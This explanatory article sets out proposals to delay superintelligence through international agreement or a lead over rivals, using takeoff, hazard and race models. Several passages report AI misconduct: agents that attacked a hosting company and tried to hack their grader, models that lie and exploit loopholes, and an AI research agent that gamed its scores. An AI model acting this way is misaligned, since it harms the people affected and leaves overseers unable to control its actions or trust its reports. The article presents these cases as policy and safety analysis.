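# International cooperation and a lead over rivals as two ways to buy time before superintelligence

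## What it means to buy time, and the two routes proposed

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet, but many researchers, and the heads of some of the companies working towards it, think it could arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe. Some of them want to buy time, which means delaying superintelligence until the safety work has caught up. Most discussion is about two routes. States, especially the United States and China, could agree to slow down together. Or one bloc or company could get far enough ahead of its rivals to slow down alone without any of them overtaking it.

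### Why time may be short

This safety work is mostly alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Present methods do this imperfectly. In July 2026, without being asked to, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, gives the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet. His other reason is that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

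How that works depends on compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models. A company can spend its compute on serving customers, on research that makes models stronger, or on safety research, and whatever goes to one use is not available for the others. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes the pace of progress as

pace = φ(F) × (research compute)^ε

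where F is the capability of the best current model, φ(F) is how productive a model of that capability makes research, and ε is how much extra compute helps. Gan sets ε at one half, so that four times the compute only doubles the pace. The feedback sits in φ(F), because stronger models help to build the next ones. Gan applies the formula to the takeoff period, the time between AI that automates the engineering of AI and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, and assumes that research at the end of it goes ten times as fast as at the beginning for the same compute. Compute meanwhile doubles every six months. Over an 18-month takeoff the two effects multiply, and progress at the end runs about 28 times as fast as at the start. The first half of the distance takes some 15 months and the second half about three.

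These inputs are assumptions. The 18 months come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, whose *How to pace the US frontier* offers the figure only as an example and warns that the staff are highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Gan also runs a version that takes 36 months. The argument depends on the shape of the curve. If it is anything like this, a government that waits for clear signs of danger will have very little time left to deal with most of the change.

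Forecasts of when AI might surpass people differ by decades. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that if the scaling laws (the regular gains in ability that come with more compute) hold for only another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A slower forecast comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the survey but adds that estimates have fallen swiftly since, and that many people now expect such systems within a decade. The survey is old for this field, and Amodei is forecasting his own company's product.

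Some sceptics also doubt the acceleration itself. Rendall and colleagues say the philosopher David Thorstad has made one of the strongest cases against a runaway feedback loop. Others point out that even very good ideas change nothing until they have gone through procurement and production. That objection applies more to the economy than to the laboratories, since a company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends. Thorstad's kind of objection is more fundamental because it challenges the feedback loop itself. If he is right, or if the survey's date is, there may be twenty years to work on alignment without any need to buy time.

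### What a delay covers

In this debate, buying time means delaying when AI reaches some dangerous level of capability. The AI Futures Project uses the word "pacing" for controlling when developers in a particular jurisdiction build AIs that exceed a set level of capability. Under this definition, AI below that level can spread as fast as customers want it, and a delay in one jurisdiction does not bind anyone outside it.

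Slowing research is therefore different from slowing the economy's use of AI, and to some extent works against it. Under one of the AI Futures Project's proposals, the US government would make leading companies use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models stronger. In Gan's example, a company at full speed uses 50% of its compute to make models stronger and 45% for customers, so customers would get more under the proposal. By Gan's formula, a tenfold cut in research compute would slow progress to roughly a third of its earlier pace.

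Supporters of buying time expect the world to change very fast even if AI development slows. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which in July 2026 published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which a US-China deal delays superintelligence to 2040. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in that scenario still doubles about every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same interview with Kokotajlo, report that he thinks freezing AI at today's level would still bring change on the scale of the internet over twenty years. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on pacing AI development in 2026. One signatory, Dean Ball, says in a remark reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he has in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still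 much faster than even today's rate".

These expectations come from people who want the policy, and the growth figures come from a scenario they wrote. Delay would also do harm if AI can do what they say it can, because some people would die of diseases that stronger models would have cured sooner. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, acknowledges this.

Buying time is also different from prohibition. A slowdown reduces the pace of capability research, and a pause stops it while safety research may go on. Both are meant to be temporary, whereas a ban may have no planned end. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". *We Must Pace the Frontier,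 Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable and asks only for a slower pace.

The size of the slowdown also matters. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capability research during the first 14 days after training. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the offer close to worthless. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50.

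### The two routes and the parties to them

An agreement buys time by removing the reason to hurry. If both sides hold back, neither falls behind, provided that each can check on the other. A lead buys time without the rival's consent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a leading power, such as the United States with its allies, building a lead large enough to use stabilising measures comfortably while change is at its fastest. The lead is the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. The time it buys, the catch-up time, is the number of months the leader could stop completely before the follower caught up. The two can differ because a follower who has been learning from the leader's work has less to learn from once the leader stops.

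Gan argues that a country that holds back alone leaves itself exposed, but if both countries hold back, each can benefit as long as it still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. The two routes can also be combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a follower might agree to let the leader keep its lead if the leader could credibly promise to share power and benefits afterwards.

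The two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, have so far done a little of both. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", though the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who announced this, said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their technological lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Days earlier, his government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control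 AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither the talks nor the military understanding limits how capable either country's models may become.

The leading companies set the pace of research and can hold back a model without waiting for a law. Amodei wants them to admit outside evaluators and then coordinate within the democracies, after which governments would seek terms with China. But he thinks a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) lists the chip restrictions and protections against model theft that he backs for that purpose. His plan therefore relies on a lead while governments seek an agreement. Sam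 Altman of OpenAI has said he agrees that AI development needs to be paced.

Third countries have some say, but less than the US and China. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats their membership in a US-China deal as a courtesy. They would follow the rules in exchange for data centers, access to the AI and a share of the wealth. The essay names the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC among the few companies able to make advanced AI chips, and its plan relies heavily on the assumption that the great powers can simply instruct such companies.

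### Greenblatt's scale of plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sets out four plans and a fifth case, E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort. He sorts them by how much political will they need. An AI-generated abstract of the post, in Pablo Stafforini's online library, summarises them as follows.

| Plan | Political will it assumes | Time for safety work | What people do with it |
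|---|---|---|---|
| A | Enough among governments for strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and take a slow, controlled path through takeoff |
| B | Enough in the US government to secure lead time | 1 to 3 years | Focused safety work |
| C | A leading company willing to spend its lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a fast and perhaps "janky" handoff to AI |
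| D | Very little: a small team inside a company, with limited compute | No set period | Get useful research out of the AIs and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost none | None | Try to raise political will |

A handoff here means entrusting further work to the AI systems themselves, so its safety depends on how trustworthy those systems are by then. Plan A relies on international agreement. Plans B and C rely on a lead over rivals, held by a state in Plan B and by a company in Plan C. Plan D applies when neither route is available.

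Ten years is 13 to 60 times as long as Plan C offers. According to the same abstract, the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgments, and nobody can test them. Although Plan A is by far the safest, Greenblatt would put most effort into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies decide the outcome.

Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* with five others, and it uses his letters with different meanings. According to the company SmarterX, Plan B there means fighting China at the head of a US-led coalition, Plan C means using up the lead under strong safety regulation, Plan D means a race with light rules, and a new Plan S means a global moratorium. Below, the letters have Greenblatt's 2025 meanings.

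### Four questions for any proposal

Anyone proposing either route has to explain how much time it would buy, who could cut that time short, what people would do with it, and what would end the need for extra time.

Current proposals range from Anthropic's 14 days per model to Greenblatt's ten years. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk. When the extra time comes also matters. The AI Futures Project would rather have it late in the takeoff period, when haste is most dangerous and the AI available to help with safety is at its best. It objects to fixed compute limits partly because they produce most of their delay early. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider starting the acceleration sooner, so that it is spread over more years and its peak is lower. By that reasoning, a proposal could buy time when it is most useful while bringing the first milestones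 forward.

A lead ends when the follower catches up, which the leader can only partly control. An agreement can end in more ways. *Introducing Plan A* identifies the largest danger as the deal simply collapsing. New START, for example, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted about two years. A party could also cheat with hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that 1.5% of existing chips might escape a search, and that a secret program running on them would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI may eventually need so little hardware that inspectors could not find it all.

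The question of what to do with the time was once the hardest of the four to answer. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the behavior that researchers needed to study. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can now study that behavior. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the main use of the pause is to have AIs at the level of top human experts work on alignment inside data centers they cannot leave. Kokotajlo also wants to give governments and the public time to settle questions that no laboratory can. He thinks alignment is probably solvable, though not in three months. If he is right, Plan C would not buy enough time at the short end of its range.

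In the scenario, the pause ends once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned. The scenario's guess is that this might happen around 2040. This leaves open who certifies alignment, and a government or company eager to resume will be inclined to certify it early. A leader slowing down alone may have to resume before then, since its rival's progress limits how long it can wait. Delay also carries risks of its own. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that aligned AI might prevent accumulates during a delay, while the risk from AI falls as alignment work proceeds. Eventually further delay does more harm than good, at a point the essay puts decades away, not centuries.

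## How much time alignment needs, and when extra time lowers the risk

A month of delay can add a great deal to safety knowledge or almost nothing, depending on how much compute researchers have, which models they can study, and how much of the work AI can do for them. Useful time is calendar time weighted by how much people learn about making AI safe. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause in which a company would turn all its compute over to customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that safety knowledge would then grow at half its usual speed, since the company would still learn something from watching its deployed models. If the company instead moved its capability-research compute into safety research, knowledge would grow 2.16 times as fast as usual. A year's pause would then add as much safety knowledge as about 26 months of ordinary work, compared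 with six months if the compute went to customers.

Gan chose these rates, which nobody has measured. They imply steeply diminishing returns. Giving safety research all of the compute, 20 times its usual share, makes knowledge grow only 2.74 times as fast.

### How long people say they need

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, asks for the most time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four of its staff (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a halt that lasts as long as alignment takes, potentially decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They want governments to prepare for a long halt mostly as a precaution, because experts disagree about how hard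 alignment is, and governments could still end the halt early. Before lifting it, governments might want to see that researchers have been solving alignment problems for several years and that experts agree the methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues add that even if alignment turned out to be quick, world leaders would need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.

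The AI Futures Project estimates that alignment needs about a decade. According to Gan's summary of its *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI research at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. The pause therefore takes up only five of the eleven years.

Greenblatt cares most about the years around the handoff of safety research to AI. He would like more than three years between the first AIs that people can trust with that work and any need to build much smarter ones, and 5 to 10 years for the whole dangerous period. He wants this time because people can still check, at least roughly, what an AI near their own level is doing. He admits that the plan for making those first AIs trustworthy is mostly a huge amount of research done with AI help.

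All three figures are judgments about how hard alignment is, and they are measured from different points. MIRI wants to stop before AI can automate AI research, while Greenblatt's three years begin after AI has done so.

### Weak models now or strong models later

The case for stopping early is that nobody can reliably predict when models will become dangerous, so a government that plans to stop at the last safe moment may miss it. Scher and colleagues also point out that once a dangerous model exists, controlling the training of new models is no longer enough. Governments would have to control who runs the existing one, which is much more intrusive.

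Alignment research may need frontier models to study, as Amodei argued in 2023 when he objected to a pause. MIRI replies that researchers would have plenty to do during an early halt, because current models already misbehave in ways their developers have tried and failed to stop. People trick them into giving forbidden answers, and the models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. But Scher and colleagues themselves expect far harder problems to appear only in models with advanced capabilities, and researchers could not observe those problems if a halt prevented such models from being built.

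The case for stopping late is that stronger models can both do safety research and be its subject. The best evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley. In it, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked as an alignment researcher on ten known failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

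For each failure, five copies worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method and had about 30 minutes on one chip to apply it to a small open model. It then saw how the trained model scored on three to five public benchmarks. Each method's overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method got zero if even one benchmark didn't improve. The researchers threw out methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the copies.

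For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the team chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The team also gave 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the AI found a better method for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The AI cost about $4 an hour and the people $150. Giving the AI a human idea to start from did not improve its results.

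The comparison between the people and the AI was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, and the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. A smaller experiment is more directly relevant to a late pause because it used a weaker model to work on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

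So AI can already speed up the part of alignment research that people know how to score. The study does not cover failures that have no benchmark, which may include new ones that appear in frontier models. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on failures that appear only when an AI works for days, because each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. They caught their AI cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. But the AI was not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more capable one might.

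*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse outcome, which could happen even if the AI isn't working against anyone. Much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check. AI could produce research that looks compelling but contains systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, and a company would then go ahead in the false belief that its next model was aligned. In that case, a year of delay would have gained no useful time, and it might have made the company more willing to resume development.

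MIRI also objects to relying on AI for alignment research because the first AIs able to do it may be too weak to solve the alignment of superintelligence quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. The plan also requires those first AIs to be either already aligned or reliably controlled. AI may still help, but these problems are a good reason not to assume that a few months with strong models will be enough.

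### How delay changes the danger in Gan's model

In single-author working papers dated November 2026, Gan, of Texas A&M University, tries to work out when a delay raises or lowers the risk. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, and checked the output himself. Most of the important inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan calls the results a scenario rather than an estimate.

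The catastrophe in the model is a loss of human control over AI, and the hazard is the chance per month that it happens, if it has not happened yet. It has two parts. State hazard comes from running a model that already exists, so it builds up with every month that people use it. Step hazard comes from training a stronger one, which may behave in ways that nobody foresaw, and it depends on how far capability rises, not on how long that takes. Safety knowledge shrinks both in the same proportion:

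hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

F is again the capability of the best model, h(F) is the state hazard, k(F) is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down without learning anything raises the risk, because the same steps still have to happen and each model is in use for longer. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues. Delay therefore lowers the risk only if S grows enough in the meantime.

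Gan adds up the hazard over the whole takeoff into a total, H, and calculates the probability of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H). In the AI Futures Project's example, an 18-month takeoff has a 75% chance of catastrophe, so H is 1.386. Gan assumes that three quarters of this hazard comes in the upper half of the capability range, which the takeoff reaches only in its last three months. The hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 at the end. One month at that final rate would carry about a 70% chance of catastrophe.

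Suppose that development stops for a year at the very start, while safety research continues with its usual 5% of compute. Each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so about 36% remains after twelve months, and H falls from 1.386 to 0.493. The year of waiting adds only 0.018, because the first model is not very dangerous. The new total is 0.511, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

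However, the 40% comes from an earlier guess by the AI Futures Project that a strict safety regime with about a year to spare would reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that regime as a year's pause and set the productivity of safety research to produce that result. The factor of 0.36 therefore restates the Project's guess in monthly terms and depends on that guess being right.

The starting risk is also at the high end of estimates. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. With the same productivity, a year's pause would reduce a 25% risk to about 10%, and a 5% risk to about 2%. The proportional reduction is similar, but the risk falls by 15 or 3 percentage points instead of 35.

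Differing estimates of how productive safety research is also largely explain why some people ask for a year and others for decades. Gan considers a cap on danger of about 5% a month for the whole industry. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times that cap, so research has to halve it almost six times. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the cap takes at least 17 months. If research were a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, it would take at least 14 years. MIRI thinks the field has made little progress so far, which would explain why it asks for decades.

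### When a month is worth most

For a short pause, Gan's model gives the value of a month as

value = m × A − w

where m is the knowledge the month adds, A is all the hazard still to come, and w is the hazard of standing still for that month. At the start A is large and w is tiny. Later A shrinks, because much of the danger has already passed, and w grows, because the current model is itself dangerous. With safety research at its usual share, a month of pause stops paying after month 15.9. If the research compute moves into safety, the pause goes on paying until month 16.7, and if everything goes to customers it stops paying at month 14.8.

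That favors an early pause, but it assumes that safety research is no more productive with strong models than with weak ones, and that everything people learn about early models still holds for later ones. Gan relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause in which the compute used for capability research goes to safety research instead. Without a pause, the risk is 75% in every row.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still holds at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
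|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both conditions are true, and even then it gains about three points. Losing half of the early knowledge does far more harm than a badly timed start. A late pause also has to come before the danger it is meant to prevent. In the scenario, the hazard exceeds Gan's cap in month 13, and a pause in month 15 cannot undo the risk people have already taken.

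But the table may understate the case for waiting. In the model, AI makes capability research ten times as productive by the end of takeoff, but makes safety research at most three times as productive in any setting tested. The model also stops counting danger once AI surpasses top human experts. If much of the danger comes after that, as Greenblatt thinks, then knowledge gained late would protect against more danger than the model counts. The length of takeoff also matters. When Gan doubles it to 36 months and adds a rival that does not pause, the leader's best starting time shifts from the first day to almost month 15.

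The disagreement over whether to pause early or late is also smaller than it looks. Takeoff begins only when AI can automate its own engineering, so even on the first day of Gan's early pause, AI could already do a good deal of the safety research. MIRI considers that too late, because it wants to stop before AI can automate its own engineering. Gan's model includes no comparison between pausing on that first day and pausing today.

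### Compute that piles up during a pause

One objection to a pause is that it would only postpone the dangerous period and make it shorter, because chip factories would keep running while research stopped. If compute keeps doubling every six months, a company that pauses for a year will have four times as much when it resumes. Under Gan's formula, it could then do capability research twice as fast as before the pause.

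Gan replies that a company doesn't have to use the extra compute for capability research. After a year's wait, it can follow exactly the path it would have taken, a year late, using an eighth of its compute instead of half. The rest can go to safety research or customers. His own scenario suggests that a fast restart removes some of the pause's benefit but not all of it. A 12-month pause followed by research at the old pace leaves a 15% risk, and a similar pause followed by research at the full share of compute leaves 20%, though the second pause also starts six weeks later.

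The reply works only if someone makes the company hold back after the pause, when it will be keen to catch up, and the company would have to hold back more after a longer pause. After five years of such growth, as in *AI 2040*, compute would be about a thousand times as large, and repeating the old path would take about 0.05% of it. Algorithms would improve too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year, which is why they want to restrict research as well as training. Gan's model leaves out two things that might soften the problem. A long pause could discourage companies from buying so many chips, and safety researchers might learn faster as their own compute grew. But a longer pause would also leave less time to respond to a rival's secret advance.

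### What waiting costs

A delay gives customers slower service and later improvements. In one of Gan's policies, a company puts all its compute into safety research for 7.5 months and then resumes at the old pace. If research is as productive as he assumes, customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have had over five years. If it is about 30% less productive, the company needs a full year of safety research and nearly all its spare compute afterwards. Customers then lose 13% of the value over five years, including all of it in the first two, and the remaining risk is 8%.

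The more serious drawback of delay is the lives lost in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book made the dangers of superintelligence widely known, compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. He argues that everyone now alive will die eventually, and superintelligence might prevent or long postpone that. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes him as writing that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Taking only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

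For many inputs, however, Bostrom finds that the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). But he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The argument's most important limit is that it counts only the interests of people alive now. People not yet born would lose everything from extinction and little from a delay, so including them favors waiting longer. Bostrom writes in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned to analyse their interests too but left this for future work. The case for speed is also weaker if ordinary medicine, or AI well short of superintelligence, can lengthen lives, because then fewer people would die waiting.

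On Gan's numbers, a first year of delay looks worthwhile even for people now alive. Somewhat under 1% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, and a catastrophe would kill everyone, the deaths during a year's pause lower each person's chance of survival by a little under one percentage point on average. The safety research done in that year raises it by 35 points if the starting risk is 75%, and by about 3 if the starting risk is 5%. Each further year helps less, because less risk is left to remove, while the deaths continue at the same rate. With a starting risk of 5%, the third year would already do more harm than good. This rough estimate relies on the same guess about the productivity of safety research as the rest of the model. If that research produced nothing, even the first year would be a net loss.

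## Racing: why rivals rush and what it costs in safety

Even if a year's delay would help nearly everyone, a rival may overtake a company or country that delays alone. Rivals race at the expense of safety only when each gains by arriving first and can get there faster by taking less care. The US military moved from biplanes to jets very quickly during the Second World War, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) note in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

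AI developers can take less care by cutting tests short or moving compute from safety research to stronger models. Rendall and colleagues expect a race between the United States and China to leave less time for alignment, divert resources from it, and make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. They think officials might even accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

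### Three games

Whether a promise to hold back could stop a race depends on what each side wants. Game theorists show this with payoff tables. In the tables below, countries A and B each choose to race or hold back, and each cell gives the value of the outcome to A, then to B. The numbers are illustrative.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for each country is to race while the other holds back.

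| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A races | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each gain a point by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1, although both could have had 5 by holding back. Assuring A that B will hold back doesn't help, because A would still race to get 6 instead of 5. Only a change in the payoffs would stop the race, such as a penalty of more than one point for racing.

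*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives this game by assuming that a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses for safety then loses security whenever its rival continues, so both cut alignment work to the minimum. But that formula omits the danger of losing control. Including it does not necessarily change the result. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe hurts both countries whoever causes it, so it cancels out when a country compares going first with letting its rival go first.

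A stag hunt differs only in the payoff for racing alone, which is now 3, less than the payoff for holding back together. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them could leave and catch a hare alone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses this game, with the same 5, 3 and 0. The payoff when both countries race could be any value between 0 and 3. Assurance can be enough to prevent a race here, since neither country wants to race if the other holds back. They may still race out of fear, because holding back alone is the worst outcome. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will race is below two thirds.

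*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt on the racers' own assumptions. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would overpower even a nuclear-armed state, and that states want above all to survive. But such a system would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it. The paper adds that AI could give such an advantage only by improving extremely fast, which is when control is hardest. A race could also provoke a war, and the power superintelligence gave to whoever ran it might end the winner's democracy. Racing alone is therefore a worse outcome than holding back together. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts both assumptions and takes loss of control seriously, but a leader who thinks control will be easy would still prefer to race alone.

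The most important input in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is also how much governments fear losing control. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers, and pausing carries none. If the two countries are nearly level and think a catastrophe would do little harm compared with the value of winning, both race. If they think it would be bad enough, both pause without needing assurance that the other will. In between, the model produces a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to pause only if it expects the other to pause too. The model also produces a case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. That case is a problem for any plan to slow down while ahead. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven co-authors belong to the Future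 of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

If the danger is small enough, there may be no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which careless play earns more points in every round. Two players who are always careful finish with 59 points each, while two who are always careless can each expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disaster. Both do better by being careless unless the chance of disaster is above about 13%. People who think AI is less dangerous than that have little reason to want a joint slowdown, even if inspectors could check it well.

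In a security dilemma, A wants only to be safe but cannot tell what B wants. Suppose A has the payoffs of the stag hunt, while B has those of the prisoner's dilemma.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This B will race whatever A does, so A should race too. If B's 6 were a 3, both could safely hold back, but A cannot see that number and has to guess it from B's behavior. A country that builds data centers only to avoid falling behind looks much like one that wants to dominate. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* also argues that what one side considers reasonable hedging looks like aggression to the other, and that diplomacy cannot entirely remove the confusion. Promises are weak evidence because an aggressive country would make them too. Assurance works only if both countries want only security and can prove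 it by doing something an aggressive country would refuse to do, such as letting inspectors into their data centers.

### How corner-cutting decides the winner

In these tables, racing is a yes-or-no choice. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, instead ask how much safety each competitor gives up. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill between 0 and µ and chooses its safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

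A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners, because giving up safety can add at most 1 to a team's score.

Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is that its own AI becomes more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the cost balance at

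s = µ / (e × n)

When more teams compete, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous. When teams are more hostile to each other, winning matters more to them. Both changes lead teams to take fewer safety precautions. Teams take more precautions when skill matters more to who wins, because cutting corners then helps them less.

Suppose two teams have skills of 0.8 and 0.5, with full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 1. In the model, if neither team knows either skill, both choose a safety of 0.5, and the better team wins with a 50% risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own skill, it sets its safety at half that skill, so the better team chooses 0.4 and wins with a 60% risk. If both skills are public, the weaker team gives up all its safety and scores 0.5. At full enmity, the leader can then keep only a safety equal to its lead, here 0.3, so the risk is 70%.

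Averaged over all possible skills, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Setting | No team knows any skills | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Half the enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill matters twice as much | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor anyone else's. When each team knows only its own skill, weak teams take large risks, and sometimes one of them wins. When teams know everyone's skill, close rivals push each other to cut safety. This second problem is worse when skill matters a lot, because close races are then more common than races in which every team is weak. When enmity is low, knowing everyone's skill can be safer than each team knowing only its own. Adding teams can also lower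 the risk if each knows only its own skill and skill matters enough, since a larger group will probably include a team skilled enough to win while being careful.

The percentages have no bearing on real AI, because the model has a single finish line and teams cannot stop, agree to slow down or learn about safety on the way. The model is more useful for showing the direction of each effect, though some of those directions change in later models.

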